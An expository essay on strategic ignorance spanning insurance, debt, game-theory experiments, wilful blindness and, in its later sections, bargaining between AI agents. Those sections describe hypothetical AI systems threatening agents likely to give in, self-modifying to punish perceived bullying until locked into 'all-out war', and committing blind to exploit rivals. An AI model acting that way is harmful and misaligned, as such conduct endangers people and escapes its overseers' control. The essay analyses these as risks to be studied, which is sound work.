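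The rules on this tradeoff vary by country and type of insurance. In the United States, the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 forbids health insurers to use genetic information to refuse coverage or set premiums, but it doesn't apply to life, disability or long-term-care insurance. An American considering a genetic test may therefore have reason to buy life insurance first.

### Debt that isn't worth investigating

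The car owner and the patient could both gain by secretly learning the truth. Shared ignorance is more stable when the truth isn't worth the cost of finding out. Tri Vi Dang, Gary Gorton and Bengt Holmström argue in *Ignorance, Debt and Financial Crises* (2012) that debt is useful for this reason. It pays a fixed amount unless the assets behind it do very badly, so most news about those assets doesn't affect what the debt is worth.

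Suppose a pool of loans is equally likely to be worth 80 or 120, and it costs a buyer 4 to find out which. A bond that promises 80 from the pool will pay 80 in either case, so nobody investigates. An 80% share of the pool is also worth 80 on average, but its actual value is either 64 or 96. At a price of 80, investigating would let a buyer avoid a loss of 16 half the time, which is worth 8 to her, so she would pay the 4. Selling the bond instead of the share therefore spares the seller from worrying about better-informed buyers.

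This protection can disappear suddenly. Suppose house prices fall and the pool is now equally likely to be worth 40 or 80. The bond is worth 60 on average, but at that price investigating saves a buyer an average of 10, because half the time she avoids a loss of 20. To keep her from investigating, the seller has to cut the price to 48, where investigating would save her only 4. A 25% fall in the bond's expected value has therefore cut its price by 40%. Dang, Gorton and Holmström see a financial crisis as this kind of change, in which debt that nobody had reason to investigate becomes worth investigating.

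Gorton and Guillermo Ordoñez show in *Collateral Crises* (2014) that a credit boom can develop when lenders go a long time without checking collateral, because borrowers with poor collateral can get loans as easily as those with good collateral. The longer this lasts, the less anyone knows about which collateral is good. A small shock that makes lenders start checking can then cause a large fall in lending and output.

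## Cooperating without looking at the costs

Some people earn trust by not finding out how much they will have to give up to keep their word. *Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) gives the example of asking a colleague to proofread a paper. A colleague who agrees at once makes a better impression than one who first asks how many pages it has, even if both end up doing the work. Crémer's firm kept its suppliers working hard by not learning about them, whereas here the person who stays ignorant is the one who might let the other down.

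### The envelope game

Hoffman et al. explain the colleague's better impression with a model they call the envelope game. Two players meet repeatedly. In each round, the first player gets a sealed envelope containing the amount she would earn by defecting, and she can open it for free. She then cooperates or defects. Her partner sees whether she looked and what she did, and can end the relationship. If he doesn't, another round follows with probability w.

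When she cooperates, she gets a and her partner gets b. When she defects, her partner gets d, which is negative, and she gets either a low amount c_l, with probability p, or a high amount c_h. Both amounts are larger than a, so she always gets more in the current round by defecting. In the model, pb + (1 − p)d is also below zero, so her partner would rather have no relationship than one with somebody who cooperates only when the temptation is low.

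Take a delivery firm that brings a shop fresh food every week. A delivery earns each of them 1. Each week the firm could skip the shop and do another job instead, which pays 2 nine times out of ten and 12 otherwise. A missed delivery costs the shop 20. There is an 80% chance that the business will continue for another week, so a firm that never asks what the other job pays, and always delivers, expects to earn 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 in total. If the firm asks, the shop finds another carrier the following week. The firm might then as well take the other job whatever it pays, which earns it 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 12 = 3 on average. So it does better not to ask. In general, cooperating without looking is an equilibrium if

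a/(1 − w) ≥ p·c_l + (1 − p)·c_h.

If the shop tolerated questions and left only after a missed delivery, the firm would have to turn down the 12 while knowing about it. That requires a/(1 − w) ≥ c_h, but here the left side is 5 and the right side is 12. A firm that doesn't ask faces the average temptation instead of the largest one. With these payoffs, the chance of another week must be at least 67% for the shop to rely on a firm that doesn't ask, and at least 92% for it to rely on one that does.

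| What the firm does | When the shop leaves | Firm expects | Shop expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks, always delivers | If the firm asks or fails to deliver | 5 | 5 |
| Takes the other job at once | After the missed delivery | 3 | −20 |
| Asks, and delivers unless the job pays 12 | As soon as the firm asks | 2.1 | −1.1 |
| Asks, and delivers unless the job pays 12 | Only after a missed delivery | 7.5 | −3.9 |

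The last row also shows that the firm would get 7.5 instead of 5 by asking in secret, so the shop has to be able to tell whether the firm asked. Hoffman and colleagues assume that nobody can look while appearing not to, and argue that this is often realistic among people because their questions and reaction times reveal that they looked.

The shop can have reason to punish a question even when the firm still delivers and no harm is done. If there is even a small chance that the firm will look, the shop does better by paying attention to whether it does, because a firm that looks will sooner or later find a 12. The shop needn't mind questions if the largest temptation is smaller than the value of the relationship, or if a missed delivery does little damage. Not looking doesn't guarantee trust, because a firm that always defects and a shop that always leaves are also in equilibrium, whatever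 the payoffs.

The firm should be ignorant only of its own costs. The shop would still want it to know exactly how much harm a missed delivery does. Hoffman and colleagues similarly argue that voters want politicians to consider the deaths a war would cause, but not its effect on their own chances of re-election.

### One encounter, and learning by trial

Cooperating without looking doesn't require a long relationship. In *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak, 2015), the first player decides whether to look at the costs, and then her partner leaves or stays. If he leaves, both get nothing. If he stays, she cooperates or defects, and the game ends.

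Suppose cooperation gives a player 3 and her partner 2, while defection costs him 8 and gives her either 1 or 5. If she looks at what defection would give her before choosing, she defects whenever it is 5, so her partner stays only if it is 1 at least 80% of the time. If she doesn't look, she cooperates as long as defection would give her no more than 3 on average, which is true if it would give her 1 at least half the time. When the chance of 1 is between 50% and 80%, her partner stays only if she doesn't look, so she doesn't look and gets 3. Hilbe and colleagues find that this range is wider when defection does the most harm at the moments of greatest temptation.

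An outsider who saw only her last decision might think she was being altruistic, because she sometimes cooperates when defecting would have left her better off. But the result depends heavily on her having no chance to look at the costs after her partner has decided to stay. If she could look then, she would, and he would expect this and leave.

Neither model requires anyone to work out these conditions. Hoffman and colleagues simulated two populations in which strategies spread in proportion to what they earn, a process that can also describe learning from rewards. For each of 50 values of a, they ran 10,000 simulations of 1,000 generations, each starting from a random mixture of strategies. Where the equilibrium conditions allowed it, some populations settled on cooperating without looking. This lasted only if enough partners were ready to leave when someone looked. Other populations ended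 up with constant defection, so the outcome depends on the starting mixture.

Hilbe and colleagues used a harder starting point, where every first player defects without looking and every partner leaves. Players occasionally compare themselves with another member of their population and tend to copy whoever earns more. Cooperation without looking can still emerge if players are sensitive enough to differences in earnings. If an AI agent's training partners can see when it looks and respond to that, the agent might therefore learn by trial and error to cooperate without looking, without representing any reason for doing so.

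### Do people trust those who don't calculate?

Not looking at the cost can also show what a person is like. Suppose helping someone will cost either 1 or 5, with equal odds. A generous person values helping at 6 and would help in both cases, so she loses nothing by agreeing without asking the cost. A calculating person values it at 2, so he would help only at a cost of 1. If he agreed without asking, he would lose 3 half the time, which makes him 1.5 worse off on average than if he had asked. If a reputation for trustworthiness is worth 1, only the generous person will agree without asking, and observers are right to trust her more.

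*Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments with economic games. In one, subjects chose whether to learn the exact cost of cooperating before they decided whether to cooperate. The other measured how long they spent considering the cost. In both, subjects were more likely to cooperate without calculating when others could observe how they made the decision. Observers trusted these cooperators more than calculating ones, and the uncalculating cooperators were in fact more trustworthy.

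The comparison between observed and unobserved decisions matters most because people might skip the calculation just to save effort, and that motive would be equally strong when nobody was watching.

Observers can also ignore costs. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* models people who decide whether to trust someone after seeing whether he contributed to a joint effort. Someone who didn't contribute may have had a good excuse, but when loyalty is uncertain, observers may still demand a costly contribution from people who claim an excuse. The contribution earns trust even if it benefits nobody, because it shows a willingness to bear costs later. This can hurt people whose excuses are true, like the competent suppliers whom Crémer's firm dropped.

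### Not knowing whom it hurts

Ignorance of what an act will cost somebody else makes it easier to let them down. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, studied this with a dictator game, in which one person decides what both will earn and the other has no say. The dictator's payoff comes first, in dollars:

| | Interests conflict | Interests agree |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 6, 1 | 6, 5 |
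| Option B | 5, 5 | 5, 1 |

When dictators knew that interests conflicted, 74% chose B, giving up a dollar so that the recipient would get four more. In another version, a coin flip determined which column applied, and dictators could click a button to find out. About half didn't click. Among dictators whose interests conflicted with the recipient's, only 37% chose B.

Perhaps some just couldn't be bothered to click. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room: Illusory preference for fairness?*, ruled this out by giving dictators two folders, one that revealed the other person's payoffs and one that didn't. Everyone had to open one, so looking took no extra effort or time. Of the dictators, 53% opened the folder that left them ignorant, and all of them chose A. The share making the fair choice fell from 78% with full information to 22% with the folders. The experiment had only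 54 subjects, half of them dictators, but a meta-analysis of 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people found an effect in the same direction. *Ignorance by Choice* (2023) reports that 40% of people avoid easily available information about how their actions affect others, and that altruistic behaviour is 15.6 percentage points less common when people can avoid this information than when they are given it.

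Much of this probably isn't strategic ignorance in the sense used here. The recipients couldn't respond, and in Larson and Capra's experiment even the experimenters didn't know who had chosen what. A dictator who stays ignorant under those conditions is probably protecting her opinion of herself, so she is more like the patient who leaves a medical result unopened. *Ignorance by Choice* reports evidence that people look for excuses to keep a positive self-image.

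### Unfair offers from people who didn't know

Ignorance becomes strategic when the other person can retaliate. In *Strategic Ignorance in Bargaining*, Conrads and Irlenbusch (2011) gave 592 participants in Cologne a similar choice, but the responder could reject the offer and leave both with nothing. When interests conflicted, option A gave the proposer 6 euros and the responder 1, while option B gave them nearly equal amounts. The responder always knew the payoffs. Conrads and Irlenbusch varied what the proposer knew about them and whether she could choose to find out.

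| Situation of the proposer | Responders willing to accept the unfair offer |
|---|---|
| Automatically informed | 11 of 16 (69%) |
| Automatically ignorant | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| Chose to look | 14 of 35 (40%) |
| Chose not to look | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| Tried to look and succeeded | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Ignorant, by choice or because an attempt to look failed | 21 of 31 (68%) |
| Free to look, but the responder can't tell whether she did | 8 of 16 (50%) |

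Responders were most forgiving of an ignorant proposer when she had no choice but to be ignorant. They were less forgiving if she had chosen not to look, and harshest on proposers who had deliberately looked and then made the unfair offer. An ignorant proposer did better when she might have tried to find out and failed. The published version, *Strategic ignorance in ultimatum bargaining* (2013), likewise concludes that strategic ignorance benefits the proposer when opponents are uncertain about her intentions.

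The groups are small, and the difference between 40% and 58% could easily be due to chance. Asking the same people about both cases gives better evidence. Of the 35 responders whose proposers had looked, 14 accepted the unfair offer, while 21 of the same 35 said they would have accepted it from a proposer who hadn't looked. That difference is statistically significant, although the second answer was hypothetical.

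Some proposers seem to have understood the advantage. About 24% chose not to look when the responder would find out, compared with 12% when he wouldn't. When responders would know about the choice, 82% of the proposers who didn't look expected an unfair offer from an ignorant proposer to succeed, compared with 36% of those who looked. *Fairness has less impact when agents are less informed* finds the same reaction among sellers, who are more likely to accept an unfair split from a buyer who didn't know it was unfair.

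### Wilful blindness

The responders in Cologne partly excused a proposer who had chosen not to know. Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, courts can refuse that excuse altogether and treat someone who deliberately avoided confirming a fact as if she had known it.

The US Supreme Court set out two requirements for willful blindness in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that borrowed the doctrine from criminal law. The defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists, and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A Hong Kong manufacturer had copied a French company's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check whether its product infringed any patents, but didn't tell him about the copying. He missed the French company's patent and gave a favourable opinion. The Court held that the manufacturer's ignorance didn't protect it.

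If ignorance brings the same penalty as knowledge, people gain nothing by not looking. But the doctrine would not cover many of the dictators in the experiments, who knew only that there was an even chance of a conflict. That probably doesn't count as a high probability, although rules against recklessness can apply to someone who knowingly takes a smaller risk. The doctrine also allows the delivery firm to stay ignorant, because the only thing the firm avoids learning is what it could gain by breaking its word.

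### Language models that reason before they answer

If calculation makes cooperation less reliable, language models that reason at length might cooperate less than those that answer at once. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado, 2025) tested this by comparing OpenAI's GPT-4o, which answers directly, and o1, which reasons first. In a public goods game, each player started with 100 points and either kept them or put them into a pool, which was doubled and shared equally. The group earns most if everyone contributes, but each player earns more by keeping the points. GPT-4o contributed 96% of the time and o1 20%. Prompting GPT-4o to reason step by step also made it less cooperative.

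These models are from 2024, so the rates may be different for newer ones. The comparison between GPT-4o and o1 also doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two models differ in their training. The prompting experiment is more convincing evidence of that effect because it keeps the model the same.

The title echoes a 2012 study by David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak, in which people who had to decide quickly gave more. That finding has replicated poorly. In a large replication, Bouwmeester et al. (2017) found a gap in giving of 10 percentage points among subjects who obeyed the time limits, but concluded that it was probably due to which subjects obeyed rather than to time pressure. The result for language models therefore can't be supported by pointing to a similar effect in people. Jordan and colleagues' result doesn't depend on the 2012 finding, because it concerns how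 people behave when others can see them calculating.

Models also differ a great deal. In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc tested ten leading models with different reasoning abilities. Only five offered more when the other player could reject the offer, and four were consistently more generous than people. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) found that off-the-shelf agents cooperate too much and respond only weakly to incentives. An agent that barely reacts to costs may behave much like one that hasn't looked at them. But Lu and colleagues also describe how to fine-tune agents to follow explicit economic preferences, including purely selfish ones, so a partner can't assume an unfamiliar agent is insensitive to temptation.

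None of these experiments tests a visible refusal to calculate. In Li and Shirado's experiments, the researchers decided which models would reason, and the models could see the payoffs either way. To test the envelope game, researchers would have to hide the cost of cooperating, let the model choose whether to see it, and show that choice to a partner who could leave.

*Moral Decision-Making Without Self-Image*, a trial registered by Hua (2026), comes closer because it lets a language model choose whether to look. The model plays the moral wiggle room game under several prompts that frame its reasoning differently, with 40 to 80 runs for each combination of prompt and condition. The hidden information is the other party's payoff, so the trial concerns avoiding blame rather than earning trust. Separately, 100 to 150 people will rate how acceptable the possible choices are, which should show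 whether they judge a selfish choice less harshly when the decision-maker didn't look.

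## AI agents that decline to inspect each other's commitments

Schelling's seller could avoid learning about the buyer's offers by going to sea. Being out of contact isn't enough for a software agent, which might work out what another agent has committed to by reading its code, running a copy of it, or reasoning about what an agent of that kind would do. To stay ignorant, the agent also has to refrain from using these abilities.

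Software may also make commitments stronger. A person who vows never to accept less than half can change his mind, but a developer can build the refusal into an agent and let the other side, or an inspector both sides trust, examine it. Nobody can fully verify such a commitment in today's language models, because reading a model's internal numbers doesn't show how it will behave in every negotiation. Most of the theory therefore concerns more capable agents, or agents with better tools for inspecting each other.

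### When the better predictor gets less

The clearest case of an agent harmed by its own ability to predict is a variant of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory. In the standard problem, a predictor offers an agent two boxes. One visibly holds $1,000. The other is closed, and holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, or nothing if the predictor expected the agent to take both. An agent that predictably takes only the closed box gets the $1,000,000.

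Gary Drescher's version, called "agent simulates predictor", gives the agent far more computing power than the predictor. The agent can run the predictor's calculation and find out what is in the closed box. Whatever it finds, taking both boxes earns the agent $1,000 more. The predictor can't simulate the agent, but it can follow this reasoning, so it leaves the closed box empty. The agent gets $1,000, while an agent too weak to simulate the predictor might have got $1 million.

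The post *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* (2015) works through a formal model by Vladimir Slepnev and a contrasting case in which the agent does well. In both, the agent and the predictor search for mathematical proofs about each other. The agent first looks for a proof that some choice earns it $1,001,000. If it finds none, it looks for a proof that some choice earns it $1,000,000, and so on down through the smaller payoffs, and it acts on the first proof it finds.

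In the successful case, the agent has stronger axioms than the predictor but can only check proofs up to a certain length. Its axioms let it prove that the predictor's reasoning is sound, and therefore that the closed box is full if and only if the agent takes that box alone. It can't prove that any choice earns more than the million, so it takes only the closed box and gets the million.

Slepnev's model swaps these abilities. The predictor now has the stronger axioms, and the agent can check proofs of any length. The agent can trace every step of the predictor's search and so prove what the box contains. If the box were full, the agent would prove that taking both boxes earns $1,001,000, and take both. If the box were empty, the agent would find nothing better than the $1,000 and again take both. The predictor proves that the agent will take both, so it leaves the box empty.

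The agent can therefore safely know that the prediction will match its choice. It loses the million when it can calculate the prediction separately from its choice, because its choice then seems unable to affect the prediction. A comment on the post points out that the losing agent can't prove that the predictor's reasoning is consistent, so one could argue that the agent is right to take both boxes. On that view, it loses partly because it has no grounds for trusting the predictor.

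The same thing can happen in the division of 10. Suppose a person plays against a machine that predicts people perfectly, and neither sees the other's demand. She knows little about how the machine works, except that it will foresee what she does. She demands 9, and the machine demands 1, because anything more would leave it with nothing. She needs no bet or oath to commit herself, because she is sure that the machine will adapt to her.

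Extra computing power can hurt the machine even though it can choose to use less. Savage's remedy of leaving the extra power unused fails for the same reason as in the card game, because it works only if the other player knows that the machine won't predict her. If the machine demands 5 without predicting her, but she still expects it to predict her and demands 9, both get nothing.

Predicting the other side is often an advantage. A player who can predict the opponent's move wins at rock-paper-scissors, and a buyer and seller who are both unsure of the going rate may each prefer the other to name a price first. Prediction is a disadvantage when the other side can benefit from the predictor's willingness to adapt.

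### Racing to commit

If agents give way to the commitments they know about, each has a reason to commit before it learns what the others have done. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) considers what could follow if agents choose entirely by expected consequences, and so don't care whether someone arranged their present options to exploit them. Such an agent threatens anyone who will probably give in and won't retaliate. It also gives in to credible threats, unless it worries enough about its reputation.

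In the game of Chicken, a driver who visibly throws out her steering wheel leaves the other driver no better choice than to yield, but if both do it at once, they crash.

Kokotajlo stresses that "first" here depends on whether an agent knows of the other's commitment when it makes its own, not on clock time. If Alice commits on Monday, and Bob commits on Tuesday without having learned of her commitment or worked it out, hers has no effect on him. An agent can therefore keep its freedom to demand more by not thinking about the other agent, but it also has to commit before it has thought about much else.

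The main danger of a commitment race is that an agent that commits early may know little about what it will later want, which other agents it will meet, or what they will consider fair. Kokotajlo compares the race to the centipede game, in which two players take turns either letting a shared pot grow or ending the game and taking the larger share. Together they gain by waiting, but each gains by stopping just before the other does. He also mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and who was lucky that she couldn't bind herself to do it.

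His worst case can happen even if neither side is greedy. Two AI systems think briefly about game theory, then modify themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other counts any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, these commitments lock them into all-out war.

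Both solutions are reasonable definitions of a fair deal. Nash's maximises the product of the two sides' gains, while Kalai and Smorodinsky's gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. Suppose Alice and Bob share 100 hours on a supercomputer. Each hour is worth 1 to whoever uses it, and Bob can use at most 50.

| Standard of fairness | Alice's hours | Bob's hours |
|---|---|---|
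| Nash | 50 | 50 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 67 | 33 |

If Alice has bound herself to the Kalai–Smorodinsky standard and Bob to Nash's, she insists on 67 hours and he insists on 50. Their demands total 117 hours, more than there are to divide, and each sees the other as a bully. If they had picked the opposite standards, their demands would have totalled only 83 hours and been compatible. The conflict arises only when each agent has adopted the standard that favours it, but an agent that considers its own interests when choosing a standard will tend to choose that one.

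Agents don't have to reject unfair demands every time, though. Suppose Bob thinks that 5 out of 10 is fair and Alice demands 6. He could accept with a probability just below 5/6. Alice then gets slightly less than 5 on average, so she has no reason to demand more than 5, however early she commits. If she sincerely thinks that 6 is fair and demands it anyway, the deal fails only about one time in six.

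This rule deters only someone who takes it into account before committing. If Alice has already bound herself to demand 9 because she believed Bob would give way, he accepts a little less than 5/9 of the time, so the deal fails about 44% of the time. She may have had good reason to think that most agents give way, and good reason not to check whether Bob was one of them.

Kokotajlo isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem and doesn't claim that disaster is the default outcome, but he argues that the stakes justify giving the problem much more thought than it has received. An agent might avoid part of the dilemma by continuing to learn about the world and about fairness while putting off any detailed thought about what particular rivals will commit to. The two are hard to separate completely, since anyone who studies bargaining learns something about how others who study it are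 likely to behave.

### Closing an information channel

DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) treats the decision to inspect the other agent's commitment as a separate move. Two agents, Alice and Bob, want the same resource. Each eventually commits to a bargaining program, a procedure for making demands that can depend on information about the other agent's program. The model divides their interaction at time T, the first moment when each agent knows exactly which program the other has committed to.

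After T, they report their demands and what they will do if they can't agree, such as walking away or fighting. If the demands are compatible, they split the resource accordingly. Otherwise, both do what they said they would. The model covers more than prices. DiGiovanni's examples are legal settlements, the allocation of computing power, and what two developers should write into the guidelines for an AI system they train together.

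Before T, an agent can act in three ways. It can commit to a program, or just to limits on which program it will use, for instance by handing the negotiation to a successor trained to be impartial. It can open or close a channel for learning what the other agent has committed to, such as a server that both sides trust. Or it can prepare by thinking more or developing better ways to commit.

An example from DiGiovanni shows why an agent might not want to seem accommodating. Alice's program demands the whole resource if it can prove that Bob's program would eventually accept. Otherwise it accepts no less than half, and fights if Bob's program disagrees. It takes everything from a program that gives in to every demand. A copy of itself would also refuse to take less than half, so it can't prove that the copy would give in, and the two can split the resource equally.

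An agent may want to close its channel until it can make the commitment it wants. Suppose Alice plans to use a sophisticated program but can't yet prove that she will. In the meantime, Bob might commit to a high demand that conflicts with her program, but only if he expects his commitment to influence her. By closing her channel until she is ready, she shows him that it won't. This is a temporary use of Schelling's tactic of being out of reach, and DiGiovanni notes the same risk, that Bob may close his channel too.

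### Making Bob pay for looking

Alice can also give Bob a reason to close his own channel. In the model, a program can respond to the other program and to features of the situation, including whether Bob looked. So Alice can register a program on the server with the clause "if Bob read this before committing, demand more".

She reasons that Bob probably looked so that he could adapt to what he found. His looking is therefore evidence that he will give in to a high demand, which gives her a reason to make one. If Bob expects this clause, he has to choose between a safe but poor deal and a risky but better one.

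Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing 100. If Bob inspects Alice's program, he finds that she demands 70 from anyone who has looked, and he takes the remaining 30. If he commits to demanding 50 without looking, he gets 50 with probability p, the chance that Alice's program leaves him that much. Otherwise they fight and he gets nothing. His average payoff from not looking is 50p, which is more than 30 if p is above 0.6. In that case, if Bob cares only about his average payoff, he refuses to look, even though looking would certainly have prevented a fight. If he is cautious, p would have to be higher for him to refuse.

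Alice can reason in the same way about Bob's program. Suppose p is 0.7 for both of them, and they settle on 50 each if both look before either has committed. Their average payoffs are then as follows, with Alice's first:

| | Bob looks | Bob stays blind |
|---|---|---|
| Alice looks | 50, 50 | 30, 70 |
| Alice stays blind | 70, 30 | 35, 35 |

Alice and Bob each do better by staying blind, whatever the other does. Both therefore stay blind, fight 30% of the time, and average 35 instead of 50, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. If p were 0.5, the game would resemble Chicken, because two blind agents would average only 25 each, and an agent that expected the other to stay blind would rather look and take 30.

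If the agents estimate p correctly, they fight at most 40% of the time, because if p were below 60%, one of them would prefer to look. Overconfident agents can fight more often. Suppose Alice commits to 60 and Bob to 50, each believing there is a 70% chance the other will accept. Alice expects 42 and Bob expects 35, so both prefer committing without looking to a guaranteed 30, and they are certain to fight.

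The value of p depends heavily on whether there is an obvious split. Poulsen and Roos's publicly blind pairs usually settled on equal shares, and if AI agents did the same, they would lose little from mutual blindness. The supercomputer example has no obvious split.

Alice's clause can also hurt her. When p is 0.7 and she has already committed, staying blind raises Bob's average from 30 to 35 but cuts hers from 70 to 35. If he knew that she demands only 60 from those who look, he would look and take 40, and she would get 60. But he has to decide whether to look before he can see what the clause says, so a milder clause can't persuade him if he can read it only by looking. Once he has looked, she gains more from the harsher one. To reassure him, she would have to publish a limit on her demands somewhere he can read it without triggering the clause.

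Bob can't solve the problem just by committing blind to a program that backs down whenever the two demands clash. Alice's program could recognise programs of that kind and demand more from them. (Safe Pareto improvements, which change how agents bargain so that none ends up worse off, aim to reduce the cost of clashes without inviting higher demands.)

### When looking does no harm

The clause only works if Alice can tell that Bob looked. A shared server can log who opened which file, but Bob might instead learn about her program from a third party or predict it from what he knows about her developer, and the log would show neither. If Bob can learn what she has committed to in secret, he avoids the higher demand.

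Being able to look undetected doesn't necessarily help Bob, however. If Alice knows that he can look in secret and would give in to the demand he found, she may demand 70 from everyone. Bob then loses the benefit of his ignorance even if he doesn't look, as in the card game. Alice might instead examine Bob's program. If she can see that its demands depend on hers, she doesn't need to know when he looked.

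Looking also probably doesn't always predict concession. Bob may look to check that the two programs will work together, or to learn what Alice considers fair. In the example, Alice gets 70 from an agent that looks and gives way, and nothing from one that looks and refuses. If she demanded 50 from every agent that looked, she would get 50 from both. So her clause gets her more on average than demanding 50 only if more than five in seven (about 71%) of the agents that look give way.

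An agent known to refuse unfair demands whatever it learns can therefore inspect another agent's commitments more safely. An updateless agent, which follows the policy it would have chosen before receiving its information, might qualify if others can verify its policy. If Bob is such an agent, the clause brings Alice conflict instead of a concession. But his firmness can't deter her if she committed before learning what kind of agent he is.

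DiGiovanni's model leaves out repeated dealings, in which both agents' reputations affect later deals. Suppose Bob looks at Alice's commitment, finds that he would get only 30, and refuses. He loses 30 today, but if later partners hear of this and leave him 50 instead of 30, he more than makes up the loss in two deals. Once others know that Alice punishes looking, they will stop looking at her commitments, and she will face more blind demands and more fights.

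Kokotajlo agrees that reputation usually matters most in ordinary life, where even a selfish person won't hand over his lunch money if that will attract more bullies. He argues that it may restrain powerful AI systems less, because a single threat may be so devastating that future dealings hardly count, a system may be hard to retaliate against, and it may not believe there are other powerful agents who would take advantage of its weakness. Repeated dealings don't rule out a race either, since an agent can gain by being the first to establish that it never gives way.

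These reasons apply most to a single dispute with very high stakes and no authority above the two sides, and least to a purchasing agent that haggles with the same suppliers every week.

### Doubts about equilibrium

Game theorists usually predict behaviour by looking for an equilibrium, and most of the results on strategic ignorance so far depend on one. DiGiovanni doesn't assume that AI agents will reach an equilibrium, or even that they have accurate beliefs about each other's commitments before T. DiGiovanni considers dropping the equilibrium assumption one of the most important starting points for a theory of AI bargaining.

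The argument for not inspecting the other agent's commitments is also a reason to doubt that the agents will reach an equilibrium. Unless they are lucky, they have to predict each other well to reach one. But an agent that learned enough about the other to predict it well might have to give way, so it has a reason to commit while still uncertain. That uncertainty could be large because there are so many conditional programs to choose from.

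A common defence of equilibrium is that agents can learn from experience, and players who repeatedly play the same game often do learn to predict each other. But an agent's past behaviour may be a poor guide to a new dispute with far higher stakes. Its earlier choices depended on its beliefs about others, which may have changed since. Someone who has watched Bob settle a thousand small invoices doesn't necessarily know what he will do when the whole company is at stake.

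Another defence is that capable agents will think alike, so each can predict the other by asking what it would do itself. This is more plausible for AI agents than for people, because two negotiators may be copies of the same model. But copies may have different instructions and evidence, and two agents that accept the same theory of rational choice can still frame the same dispute differently. An agent also has an incentive to stop thinking like the other if it is confident that the other will then give way.

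*Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* describes a related problem for updateless agents. Because such an agent is "going in blind", it is much less able to tell which equilibrium it is in. Even if every agent tried to play its part in some equilibrium, they might pick different ones, just as the two supercomputer users picked different standards of fairness.

However, agents can fight even in equilibrium. Suppose both commit blind, and each demands 60 one third of the time and 40 otherwise. A demand of 40 always succeeds, and a demand of 60 succeeds two thirds of the time, so both demands earn 40 on average. No other demand earns more, so this is an equilibrium. The agents predict each other's odds perfectly and prefer committing blind to a certain 30, but they still fight one time in nine, when both demand 60. Equilibrium analysis may still miss how much more often the agents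 would fight if their beliefs about each other were wrong.

Another fair objection is that costly fights are rare among people, even though people predict each other imperfectly. Kokotajlo replies that such fights do happen, especially where nobody enforces the law, and that AI systems should be less prone to them than people are. How common these fights become among AI agents depends partly on how the first agents respond to each other's threats. An early commitment to a high demand works well for an agent if most others give way, but if most refuse, it mainly leads to fights that the agent could have avoided by asking for less.

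## Commitments that can replace ignorance

An agent that can bind itself may not need to stay ignorant. If the first player in the card game could commit to naming a colour by coin toss, she could look at the card in full view of the second player. He would contradict her as before, and each would expect 25. Binding also lets the agent use what it learns for other purposes. The negotiator selling the building could learn about the Friday deadline and book the movers in time, provided the buyer can verify that she cannot accept less than a minimum price the company has already fixed. But if that minimum is too high, the company loses the sale even when a lower price would have been worth taking. Whoever chooses the commitment usually knows less at that point than the agent will know later.

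### Updateless agents

Updateless agents build this kind of binding into the way they decide. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto, 2024) explains the idea with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, a stranger asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, he gives the agent $1,000, but only if he predicts that it would have paid on heads. An agent that decides after seeing heads has nothing to gain by paying, so it keeps its money, and a good predictor gives it nothing on tails. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before the toss, even after seeing how the coin landed, so it pays on heads and averages 0.5 × $1,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $450.

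The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a comment on Soto's post that such an agent never needs to stay ignorant of anything, because it reacts to each fact as its earlier self would have wanted. He made one exception, for someone who deliberately punishes the agent for having learned something, and argued that this person should lose by doing so. Alice's clause against readers fits this argument, because it gains her nothing if Bob visibly won't give way.

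Soto agrees that an updateless agent can learn new things. But it still has to decide which of its later actions will depend on which facts before those facts influence it. In Chicken, for example, it can plan to swerve only if the other driver dares, which invites him to dare, or plan to dare regardless, which risks a crash. Which plan is better depends on what the agent believes about other drivers when it fixes the plan. It can't avoid this by learning everything first and then choosing which facts to use, because that choice would already depend on the facts.

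Two updateless agents with different starting beliefs can therefore settle on plans that clash. Soto has seen no convincing argument that very capable agents would share beliefs that prevent this. Greater intelligence makes many tasks easier, but Soto compares bargaining to playing Go against a copy of oneself, because the opponent's skill grows too. Agents' skill at coordinating might grow faster than their skill at tricking each other, but that is an extra assumption.

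A reader of the post suggested a compromise in which agents stick to their earlier plan when they observe something new but can revise it when they work something out by thinking. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking. Soto replied that other agents might not accept the same rule, and might still try to gain by committing before they think.

### Revising a plan after a surprise

An agent that fixes its plan early may also overlook a possibility entirely. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) propose that an agent that thinks of a new possibility should ask what probability it ought to have given that possibility at the start, and then follow the plan that would have been best with that probability.

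In their example, Alice plays Chicken against someone who predicts her plan and moves first. She gets 0 if she dares and he swerves, −1 if she swerves and he dares, and −10 if they crash. An ordinary predictor swerves if he foresees that she will dare whatever he does. A "crazy" predictor always dares. If the chance of meeting a crazy one is c, always daring gives her an average payoff of −10c. Planning to swerve whenever he dares gives her −1, because both kinds of predictor then dare. So she should always dare only if c is below 10%.

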